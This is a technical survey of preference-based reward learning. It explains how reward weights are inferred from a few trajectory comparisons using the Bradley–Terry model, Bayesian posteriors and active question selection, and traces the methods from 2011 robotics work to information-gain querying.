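# Inferring reward weights from a small number of trajectory comparisons

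## Reward weights, trajectory comparisons and the choice model

Preference-based reward learning methods estimate what a person wants from a machine by asking the person to choose between examples of its behaviour. For example, the person might watch two short drives, or two movements of a robot arm, and say which is better. An algorithm uses a series of these answers to estimate how much the person cares about each measurable aspect of the behaviour, such as speed, distance to other cars, or entry into an area that should stay clear. A planner can then search for behaviour that scores well under those estimates, including in situations the person never saw.

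Most of the methods come from robotics and research on automated driving, where every answer takes a person's time and studies often work with a few dozen answers or fewer. Their statistical core is the standard model of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and statisticians later used for taste tests and sports results. Researchers have since applied it to generated text. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer from a user's choices between pairs of outputs how that user trades off as many as 29 quality scores.

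### Why ask for comparisons

A designer could instead write the reward function by hand, as a rule that gives every behaviour a score. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) object in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that hand-written rewards often miss something that becomes important in a new situation, and that the end user, not the designer, should decide what a robot optimises. Asking the user for the numbers does not help much, because people struggle to say how much reward an action deserves (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*).

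The other obvious source is demonstration, in which a person performs the task and an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain the performance. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. It works poorly when the person can't perform the task well, and almost everyone finds it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints. It can also fail when the person performs the task well. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers of a simulated autonomous car. The car drove in the student's own style, another student's style, an aggressive style and a defensive style, and the students weren't told which was which. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and to believe that the style they preferred was their own. A study of 15 students in a simulator can't establish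 how large the gap is between how drivers in general drive and how they want to be driven, but it shows how a faithful demonstration could teach a car the wrong reward.

Comparisons avoid both difficulties, but each answer about two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh emphasise in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for these methods. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 candidate rewards, and fewer if the person sometimes errs. Ratings would carry more information, but the same paper lists their heavier mental load as a drawback.

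### Features and weights

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one drive or one arm movement. A feature is a measured property of a state or trajectory. Basu, Singhal and Dragan used seven features in their driving experiments, including speed, alignment with the road and distance to other cars. Summing each feature over the trajectory gives a short list of numbers, Φ. Features can also describe the trajectory as a whole, such as the minimum distance to the closest car (Bıyık, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, 2022).

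The usual assumption is that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features:

R = w·Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

The reward weights w determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. Since the designer chooses the features and the computer can measure them, w is the only unknown, and learning the reward means estimating a few numbers.

Linearity is a strong assumption. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) argues that linear rewards cannot express many preferences that people have. Bıyık's example is a robot that plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, to which each user assigns a different value. A linear reward over the robot's shots always reaches its maximum near a corner of the area the ball can reach, so no linear reward fits a user whose favourite target is in the middle. After 15 questions, a more flexible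 model predicted users' choices significantly better than the linear one. A designer can often repair a linear reward by adding features, such as distance to the middle target, but each added feature brings another weight to estimate from the same few answers.

The word "sparse" has two uses in this literature. Sparse data means few comparisons, or comparisons that each carry little information. Sparse weights means that most entries of w are zero, so the person cares about only a few of the listed features. Neither implies the other. For example, someone may care about twenty features but have answered only five questions.

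### From a choice to a probability

People make mistakes, and they waver when two trajectories are about equally good. A pairwise preference, the statement that one of two trajectories is better, is therefore only noisy evidence about w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring a trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)))]

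The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick either trajectory, and as β grows the probability that they pick the higher-reward one approaches 1.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the first fraction by exp(βR(A)) gives the second, which depends on the trajectories only through the difference between their features. A constant added to every reward cancels out, as does any feature on which the two trajectories agree. If a feature has the same value for both trajectories in every comparison, the comparisons provide no direct evidence about its weight.

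If the person never errs, the answer "A over B" means that w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is greater than zero. The weights that satisfy this all lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The answer therefore rules out all weights on the other side. With a finite β, the answer only lowers the probability of those weights, and lowers it more the further they lie from the boundary.

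Bradley and Terry's original model gave each object its own positive strength π, without using features. Object i beat object j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting π = exp(βR) recovers the formula above. With features, all trajectories share the same weights, so comparing two drives also gives information about a third that nobody has compared.

The logistic curve is a convention, and Bıyık also uses a version with the cumulative normal curve instead. The assumption that a single reward lies behind all the answers is a more serious concern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because they are differences between the same three rewards. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people whose attention varies from pair to pair will generally break this rule. A Bradley–Terry fit to their answers still produces a reward,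 but that reward can reverse the ranking they would give on reflection. The rule also can't detect a consistent habit, such as favouring whatever looks familiar, which then enters the estimated reward as if it were a considered preference.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference turns the choice model into an estimate of w. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any answers arrive. The likelihood of a particular w is the probability that a person with those weights would have given the observed answers. If each answer depends only on the weights and the question at hand, the likelihood is a product with one Bradley–Terry factor per comparison. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after the comparisons:

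posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The posterior seldom has a convenient formula, so most methods draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In its simplest form, MCMC starts at some weights w and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new weights have a higher posterior probability, it moves to them. If they have a lower one, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old, and otherwise stays put. After many steps, the visited weights form a sample from the posterior. The calculation uses only ratios, so it doesn't require the posterior's normalizing constant. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) has a typical set-up, with a uniform prior over a range of weights, the logistic likelihood and MCMC sampling. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based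 on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) also samples constraint indicators, which equal 1 for features that count as constraints and 0 for the rest.

Someone who needs a single set of weights can use either the MAP estimate, which has the highest posterior probability, or the posterior mean, which averages over the whole distribution. Shen and colleagues use the mean because it has the smallest expected squared error. The two can differ noticeably when the posterior is lopsided, as it often is with few comparisons.

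### Three trajectories

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes. We describe each route by two features: the minutes it saves over a standard route and the number of times it enters a hazard zone.

A = (2, 1)  B = (1, 0)  D = (4, 1)

The person prefers route B to route A, giving up one minute of saved time to avoid the hazard, so −w₁ − w₂ > 0. They also prefer D to B, so saving three more minutes outweighs one hazard entry, and 3w₁ + w₂ > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 2w₁ > 0, so saved time counts in a route's favour. Dividing both inequalities by w₁ shows that the hazard penalty, −w₂/w₁, is between 1 and 3 minutes.

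Before the first answer, w could point in any direction, a full 360 degrees. The first answer narrows the range to 180 degrees, and the second narrows it to about 27. The amount of narrowing depends on which routes are compared. Comparing D with A, for example, would have revealed nothing about the hazard, since both routes enter it once. Noiseless answers don't favor any direction within the remaining range, so a penalty of 1.1 minutes fits them exactly as well as one of 2.9.

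### The scale problem

The Bradley–Terry likelihood does distinguish between weights that fit, though in an unhelpful way. Take a penalty of exactly two minutes, set β = 1, and multiply the weights by a growing factor:

| Weights (minutes, hazard) | Reward difference in each comparison | Likelihood of both answers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0.53 |
| (2, −4) | 2 | 0.78 |
| (10, −20) | 10 | 0.9999 |

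All three rows describe the same trade-off and rank every possible route identically. The likelihood still rises as the weights grow, because larger weights produce larger reward differences, which give the observed answers higher predicted probabilities. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, trace this difficulty to a 1957 result by Ford about sports teams. The estimated strengths are all finite only if there is no way to split the teams into two groups so that one group won every game against the other. In the example, D beat B and B beat A, so D forms such a group on its own. Butler and Whelan observe that when an iterative fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that the estimate does not exist. A small set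 of answers from a careful person can easily produce this problem.

The ambiguity arises because β and w appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β. Shen and colleagues express this using the temperature τ = 1/β, noting that (w, τ) and (cw, cτ) give identical choice probabilities for every positive c. The original model has a different ambiguity. Its strengths have meaning only as ratios, which means that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Statisticians remove this ambiguity with linear constraints, such as a fixed sum of scores, which Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) study in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

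The length of w measures how consistently the person chooses. Suppose the person answers each of the two questions four times, choosing one trajectory three times and the other once. A finite estimate now exists. With β = 1, the fitted reward difference in each comparison must be ln 3, about 1.10, to give odds of three to one, so the weights are (1.10, −2.20). The penalty is still two minutes, and the error rate determines the length of w. Weights of (10, −20) would describe someone with the same priorities who almost never chooses the lower-reward trajectory.

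Estimates of β therefore mean little without the scale of the accompanying weights. In a pilot with a few real users, Basu, Singhal and Dragan first estimated each user's weights, then searched for the β that best explained the user's answers to further questions. The average β was 1.6 when users only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named the feature behind each choice. The second method tended to select pairs that differed on very few features, so β may have been higher because the questions were easier.

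### Fixing the scale

A flat prior over all weights does not solve the problem. The likelihood approaches 1 as the weights grow within an unbounded wedge of the weight space, so the posterior's integral is infinite. An MCMC walk would drift outwards indefinitely, because a step from (1, −2) to (2, −4) is always accepted, while the reverse step is accepted only 69 per cent of the time. The scale therefore has to be constrained, and there are three common ways to do it.

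The analyst can choose a prior that makes large weights improbable, such as a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. Another option is to hold the weight vector w to unit length, so that only its direction is unknown. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) normalise their sampled weights this way in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* before comparing policies' scores under them. The analyst can also fix one weight in advance, say w₁ = 1, and express the others relative to it.

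With plenty of comparisons that pull in different directions, the choice matters little. With two comparisons it matters a lot. For the delivery robot, the most probable hazard penalty, in minutes, works out as follows:

| Way of fixing the scale | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prior on each weight, standard deviation 1 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Unit length, all directions equally likely beforehand | 1.15 | 1.91 |
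| Minutes weight fixed at 1, flat prior on the penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first entry contradicts one of the person's own answers, since a penalty below one minute would favour A over B. This happens because small weights and β = 1 together make the probability of every answer close to one half. The prior keeps the weights near zero, and the second comparison affects them more than the first because its features differ more. Combining a standard normal prior with a fixed β amounts to assuming that the person is rather unreliable, and an analyst who overlooks this assumption may mistake the result for a finding about hazards.

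Fixing w at unit length also limits the choice probabilities. If w has length 1 and β is also 1, the probability of preferring B to A cannot exceed about 0.80, however strongly the person feels. Shen and colleagues face the same limit because their weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and they rescale the feature differences. Fixing the temperature at 1 would therefore confine every choice probability to between 0.27 and 0.73, so they estimate the temperature along with the weights and give it its own prior. Without that prior, perfectly consistent answers would push the temperature estimate to zero, just as they pushed the weights to infinity before. In simulations, their nominal 90 per cent intervals for the temperature-scaled weights contained the true values 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. The simulated users' weights came from the assumed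 prior and their choices from the assumed model, so these results confirm the calculation but do not show how well the model describes real people.

Fixing one weight gives the answer that is easiest to read, a penalty in minutes per hazard entry. It also suits cases where part of the reward is already known. In work on constraints, the known part is the nominal reward, and the penalty weight is the unknown amount a constraint feature subtracts from it. The value in the table stays at 2.00 because the two questions are symmetric around it, but this doesn't show how wide the posterior is. At β = 1, only 43 per cent of the probability lies between 1 and 3 minutes, and 13 per cent lies below zero, which would mean the person prefers to enter hazards. At β = 10, the share between 1 and 3 rises to 93 per cent. If the analyst rules out negative penalties in advance and keeps β = 1, the MAP estimate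 stays at 2 while the posterior mean moves to about 2.5.

Fixing a weight also assumes that the person cares about that feature, and in the expected direction. If someone is indifferent to saving time, no finite number of minutes can express their hazard penalty, and setting w₁ = 1 rules out their weights before the first question.

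## 2011–2018: from comparing policies to estimating weights

Early work on trajectory comparisons aimed to find a good policy (the rule by which a machine picks an action in each state), not to measure what a person values. It used estimates of the reward only to guide that search. Estimating reward weights became the goal in 2017, in research on automated driving.

### Ranking whole behaviours

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots. An engineer may know how the swarm should behave but not what any single robot should do, and so can't write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its task. Simulation is little help because it becomes computationally demanding for large swarms and ignores manufacturing differences between the robots. But the engineer can still watch two attempts and say which came closer to the goal.

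The procedure repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm then fits a score to the rankings, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well and differs from those already shown. Akrour and colleagues thought the method had to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings to be practical.

Without a simulator, they could not rely on features such as the distance to an obstacle, so they built features from the robot's log of sensor and motor readings. A clustering algorithm groups similar readings, and a trajectory's features are the fractions of time the robot spends in each group. The score is a weighted sum of these fractions, the same linear form that later methods use for the reward.

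The fitting step finds the shortest weight vector that scores each preferred trajectory at least 1 higher than its rival, a required gap called the margin. Shortfalls are allowed but penalized. The margin solves the scale problem because longer weights bring no benefit once every gap is wide enough. For the delivery robot's two answers, B over A and D over B, the calculation gives weights of (1, −2), a hazard penalty of exactly two minutes. Any penalty between 1 and 3 minutes is consistent with the answers, but the result doesn't show that range.

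The weights were also hard to interpret. Each belonged to an unnamed cluster of sensor readings and could change during training, because it depended on which policies the expert had seen so far. A state that distinguished the better policies early in training might have no weight later.

The same group then studied how to choose which trajectory to demonstrate. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) considered all the weight vectors consistent with the rankings so far. Ideally, the algorithm would take the higher of a candidate trajectory's reward and the current favourite's reward under each of these weight vectors, average the results, and demonstrate the candidate with the highest average. Computing that average required too much computation, so they divided the weight vectors into those that favour the candidate and those that don't, and represented each set with one margin-based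 solution.

They tested the method on a simulated car that must climb out of a valley and on a simulated course of cancer treatment. A fixed rule stood in for the expert. In the cancer task, it ranked first whichever treatment left the lower total of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. In both tasks the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 iterations. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two iterations for the cancer task and about seven for the car, but it started from an expert's demonstration, while the new method got only one bit of information from each ranking.

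### A Bayesian model of short comparisons

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli objected in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that the 2011 method needs trajectories long enough to show how a policy divides its time between states. Their method uses comparisons of short snippets instead. The computer picks a starting state, runs two policies from it for a few steps, and shows the expert both trajectories. The expert says which one is more like the target behaviour.

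They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ. To compare two trajectories, they add up the differences between their states and actions at each time step. Let d(A, θ) be the average difference between trajectory A and the trajectories that policy θ would produce from the same start. The probability that the expert picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = F([d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)] / σ)

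where F is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets the amount of noise. If both trajectories are equally far from the target, the probability is one half. If B is much further away, the expert almost certainly picks A.

Combining the answers with a normal prior on θ gives a posterior over policies. Wilson and colleagues sampled from it using Hybrid Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to move towards more probable regions. Estimating d and its slope requires running each candidate policy many times, so this needs a good simulator. The method selects the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability.

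This has the structure of Bayesian reward learning, but it infers a policy instead of reward weights. A trajectory that does the job better than the expert's target still counts as worse, because it departs from the target. The learned policy is also specific to one system. If the machine or its surroundings change, a planner can't use the policy's parameters to find a new way to achieve the expert's goal, because they don't specify that goal.

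Wilson and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing questions. One, query by disagreement, draws a starting state at random and two policies from the posterior. If the policies' trajectories from that state differ by more than a threshold, the expert compares them. Otherwise the computer draws again, and after a fixed number of failures it uses the pair that differed most. The threshold is the difference at which the response model predicts the answer with 95 per cent probability, which spares the expert from judging near-identical clips.

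The second rule, expected belief change, generates a set of candidate questions and estimates how far each possible answer would move the posterior. It weights the two movements by the predicted probabilities of the answers and picks the question with the largest total. Since there are only two answers, the total simplifies to

2 × average over θ of |P(A over B | θ) − P(A over B)|

where the second probability is the average prediction across the posterior. Suppose half the plausible policies give A a 90 per cent chance and the other half give it 10 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent, and the expected change is 0.8. If every plausible policy gives A a 50 per cent chance, the expected change is zero, since neither answer would favour one policy over another.

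The tests used four standard control problems. A program with access to a hand-designed target policy simulated the expert, making random errors according to the assumed response model.

| Task | Policy parameters | Benefit of choosing questions over asking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Swing a two-link robot into a handstand | 12 | Slight, as 25 random questions were enough |
| Drive an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | Large: 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones |
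| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | Large |
| Keep a bicycle upright | 100 | Slight |

The algorithm learned the target policy in every task, even from random questions. In the car and pole tasks, many different policies behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart and later questions tended to repeat earlier ones. The bicycle trials started close to balance, where bad policies soon become easy to recognize, and random questions worked well there. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. Because the simulated expert followed the assumed response model exactly, the tests measure how well the inference works but don't show how people would answer.

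### From policies to reward weights

Sadigh and colleagues treated the reward itself as the unknown. The fullest account of their method is Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017). For each question, the user sees two ways their car could drive through the same traffic scenario, defined by a starting position and another car's movements, and says which is better.

The reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. Before the first answer, every weight vector of length 1 or less is equally likely. Each answer updates this distribution using the Bradley–Terry model.

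For sampling, Sadigh replaced the logistic curve with a simpler one. If an answer favours A over B, the probability of w is multiplied by

min(1, exp(w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B))))

Weight vectors that agree with the answer keep their full probability, and the others lose more the more strongly they disagree. After the delivery robot's first answer, even the weight vector that disagrees most with "B over A" keeps about 24 per cent of its probability. The simpler curve also removes the advantage that the logistic curve gives to long weight vectors, so (0.1, −0.2) and (0.4, −0.8) now fit the robot's two answers equally well.

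Like the logistic curve, the simpler curve is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never bends upwards. A product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the posterior stays log-concave however many answers arrive. It therefore can't have separate peaks, which makes MCMC much more dependable because there are no isolated regions for the random walk to miss. The simpler curve also peaks at zero for every answer, so the walk can start there without a search for the most probable weights.

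### Removing volume

The computer then chooses a question based on how much "volume" the answer would remove. Volume here means the total probability left before rescaling, and each answer removes some of it by lowering the probability of weights that disagree with that answer. Because the user could give either answer, the computer calculates the volume each would remove and searches for the question that makes the smaller amount as large as possible.

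In the delivery robot example, the two answers, if free of error, left a hazard penalty between 1 and 3 minutes, a range of about 27 degrees. If the next question offers to save five more minutes in return for one more hazard entry, every remaining weight vector favours accepting, so the expected answer would remove nothing. If the offer is about 1.6 minutes, either answer removes half the range, about 13 degrees.

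In the Bradley–Terry model, the volume that one answer removes equals the predicted probability of the other answer. The rule therefore favours questions whose two answers look equally likely, but a later proof showed that such questions can be useless.

Sadigh and colleagues constructed each pair of drives from scratch instead of searching a list generated in advance. A car can't jump sideways or stop instantly, so the computer can't pick an ideal feature difference without finding two possible drives that produce it. They replaced the full distribution over weights with a set of samples, which makes the volume calculation a smooth function of the starting position and the cars' controls. An optimiser can then adjust those controls step by step, and the resulting drives obey the dynamics because the simulator computes them from the controls.

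Choosing the best next question without planning further ahead is a greedy strategy. Sadigh proved that this strategy needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume. This holds even if the best strategy plans its questions in advance and adapts to the answers. For example, if the best strategy used 10 questions, 30 greedy ones would remove at least 95 per cent as much volume. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since a question removes less volume if earlier answers have already removed some of the same weights.

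The bound assumes that people err as the model predicts, that sampling adds no error, and that the optimiser always finds the best question. The last assumption is doubtful because the search can get stuck at a question that is only better than similar ones, so Sadigh makes no strict convergence claim for the algorithm as run. Even when the assumptions hold, the bound concerns only volume. If the possible drives never separate two features, no strategy can learn their individual weights, and the greedy strategy can match the best one without learning them.

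### Simulated drivers and real ones

In the driving simulations, an ideal user answered according to hidden weights. Sadigh measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the hidden ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. After 200 questions, the distributions for all five weights were concentrated near the true values.

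Two simpler methods served as comparisons. One picked scenarios at random and showed the best drives for two weight vectors drawn from the current distribution. The other chose questions by volume removal, but from a fixed list. The full method did significantly better than both, with t(1999) = 122.4 against the first and 35.4 against the second. These figures show a consistent advantage, but they don't measure how many questions the method saved.

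In another simulation, the algorithms chose feature differences directly, without finding drives to match. Choosing questions actively still helped, but constructing them from scratch no longer did better than searching a list. A list can cover a space of five feature differences quite well, whereas constructing questions had helped in the main simulations because a list covers the far larger space of possible drives poorly.

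In the user study, each person answered 10 questions. The weights started from a reference distribution, so the answers were needed only to personalise an existing estimate. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate drives planned with their learned weights, with a slightly altered version of those weights and with a heavily altered one. They tended to prefer the drives based on the learned weights.

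However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh concluded that the study didn't yet show that people could use the method to personalise a car. She blamed the limited features and simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, since ten answers can change five weights only by a limited amount. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that the method captured individual preferences, because people would also give high ratings to a sensible driving style that suits nearly everyone.

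### Asking in batches

Constructing each question was slow. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured an average of 79 seconds per question for driving and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. They cut this to about 4 to 6 seconds by sampling 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and choosing ten questions at a time. They acknowledged that the advance sampling made the time comparison somewhat unfair.

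The ten individually best questions are often nearly identical. The most successful remedy starts with 200 promising questions, finds the two most alike, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. Because the method can't use the answers to earlier questions in a batch to choose later ones, it usually needs more answers than choosing questions one at a time. But the slower one-at-a-time method did poorly in two of the five simulated tasks, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to the optimiser getting stuck.

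Their study with 10 users went up to 150 questions. About 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving in a fixed-speed scenario, and about 100 for reasonable results in a ball-throwing task. This time some individual differences appeared. Most users had similar driving weights, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. In the throwing task, users differed in which basket they preferred. Since each weight belonged to a named feature, the researchers could see these differences directly in the estimated weights.

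### Rewards without hand-made features

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment of behaviour. People compared clips one or two seconds long. Training adjusted the network to make their answers more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the sum of the network's rewards over each clip. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the estimated reward and produced new clips for people to compare.

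The great advantage was that nobody had to write down the features. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, whose reward is hard to specify by hand, from about 900 answers given in less than an hour.

Learning the reward with a neural network took many more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human answers for each of their standard simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. Sadigh's users gave 10 answers each, and her simulations used up to 200. The tasks differ too much for an exact ratio, since Sadigh's algorithm had five well-chosen features and a known model of the car, while the Atari agents learned from screen images. But a network would be expected to need more comparisons, because it has far more parameters than a short list of weights. According to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, the larger number of parameters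 also makes it harder to choose informative questions.

With this change, the method also lost its readable weights. Bıyık and Sadigh could see one user's unusual attitude to crashes in that user's collision weight. A neural network has no single number for collisions, so a researcher would have to infer the attitude from the network's scores for many test clips.

Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the answers, rather than computing a posterior over rewards, and asked about clips on which the networks disagreed. Disagreement is a useful sign of uncertainty, but several networks can make the same mistake, and a few fitted rewards can't represent every reward consistent with the answers. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement gave worse results than choosing them at random.

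OpenAI and other companies later adapted this approach to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Robotics researchers continued to work with small sets of weights, partly because a user will rarely answer thousands of questions about one robot. From 2020, some of them combined the two approaches by sampling from a posterior over the weights of features that a neural network had learned.

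## From 2019: choosing comparisons that people can answer

Volume removal favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. This can happen because people with different priorities would answer differently, or because the two trajectories are so alike that anyone would have to guess. The answer reveals something about the person's weights only in the first case. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal doesn't distinguish the two cases, and proposed a rule that does.

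The 2019 paper's example is a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a robot using volume removal splits the range in half by asking the person to choose between, say, 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would be useful if the person could see the difference, but they probably can't.

### A useless question with a perfect score

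Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, averaged over the current distribution of weights. Each answer removes a volume equal to the other answer's probability, so the expected volume removed is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of ½ when p = ½. If A and B are the same trajectory, their rewards are equal under any weights. The Bradley–Terry model then gives each answer a probability of one half, so p = ½ and no other pair can score higher. But the answer carries no information, because every weight vector predicted it equally well. Sadigh's original version of the rule, which maximises the smaller of p and 1 − p, has the same flaw.

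Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues think this was because optimisers seldom found the global maximum and tended to stop at a pair that scored higher than similar pairs but not higher than all others. Such a pair could still be informative. The theorem applies to the logistic curve but not to Sadigh's simpler curve, which *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) used. Under the simpler curve, every weight vector keeps its full probability after a comparison of identical trajectories, so the comparison removes no volume.

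### Information gain

The new rule picks the question whose answer should most reduce the entropy of the distribution over weights. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The expected reduction, or information gain, equals

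H(p) − average over w of H(P(A over B | w))

H(p) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The average after the minus sign is the person's uncertainty, or how close someone with given weights would be to guessing. A question therefore scores well when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

Suppose the delivery robot's hazard penalty is equally likely to be one minute or three. The minutes weight is 1 and β is 2.94, so people pick the better of two routes 95 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1. The first question offers the same route twice, and each of the others offers a riskier route that saves time.

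| Question | Chance of choosing the riskier route if the penalty is 1 minute | Chance if it is 3 minutes | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical routes | 50% (either route) | 50% (either route) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Save 2 minutes for one more hazard entry | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Save 5 minutes for one more hazard entry | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.001 |

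Volume removal scores the identical routes and the two-minute offer the same. For both questions, the average prediction is 50 per cent and the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit. With identical routes, the person's uncertainty is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. With the two-minute offer, someone who answers with 95 per cent reliability has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both rules use the predicted answers for a set of sampled weights. A question that the person would answer at random scores zero under information gain, as it does under Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change.

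The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the most informative question at each step is close to optimal, as Sadigh had proved for volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) dropped that claim. The proof requires diminishing returns after every possible answer, but with information gain, a particular answer can make a later question more informative. The evidence for information gain is therefore mainly experimental.

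### "About Equal" answers

People who can't tell two trajectories apart could also be allowed to decline the choice. Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With β = 1, the three probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))]

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B))]

P(About Equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(A) × P(B)

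Setting δ = 0 removes the "About Equal" answer and recovers the Bradley–Terry model. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the model gives a 46 per cent chance of that answer when the two trajectories have equal rewards and a 10 per cent chance when their rewards differ by 3.

The extra answer also fixes volume removal, but only narrowly. With three possible answers, the expected volume removed is at most ⅔, and it reaches that only when all three are equally likely. An identical pair now scores 0.64, so it no longer reaches the maximum but is still close to it.

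An "About Equal" answer is informative because it implies that the difference in reward is small. When the researchers discarded these answers in simulation, learning slowed in three of four tasks and barely changed in the fourth. They also tested the case where δ is unknown and varies from person to person. Estimating δ along with the weights worked less well than knowing it, but better than forcing people to choose.

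### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question from its information gain. The robot stops asking when even the best available question has a negative net value. The penalty can be the same for all questions or vary. In one experiment, they made it lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, on the theory that people find these easier to interpret.

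The proof that this is the right time to stop assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the question. Earlier answers then can't increase the information that a later question, chosen in advance, gives on average. So if the best question now isn't worth its cost, no fixed list of questions is worth its total cost.

This argument leaves out plans in which the first answer determines the second question. In such a plan, two questions can be worthwhile together even though neither is worthwhile alone, so the rule can stop too early.

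An analyst also has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the person's time. The researchers set this rate by simulation. They ran 100 simulated users until the estimates had barely changed for three questions in a row, found the rate that would have stopped each run at that point, and used the average for 100 new users. The resulting stopping points were close to the best available. Real users' true weights are unknown, so an analyst would have to trust that the simulated users were similar enough to them.

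### Measuring success in simulation

The experiments scored learning with the average cosine that Sadigh had used, known as the alignment metric. With true weights w*, it is

m = average over sampled w of (w·w*) / (|w| |w*|)

It ignores the length of the weights, so it measures priorities and not consistency.

A high cosine can hide a large error in a trade-off. If the delivery robot's true weights are (1, −2) and the estimate is (1, −1), the estimated hazard penalty is half what it should be, but the cosine is still 0.95. The metric also depends on units. If we measure time in seconds instead of minutes, the same mistake gives a cosine above 0.999. Bıyık and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each feature to have the same variance under random behaviour.

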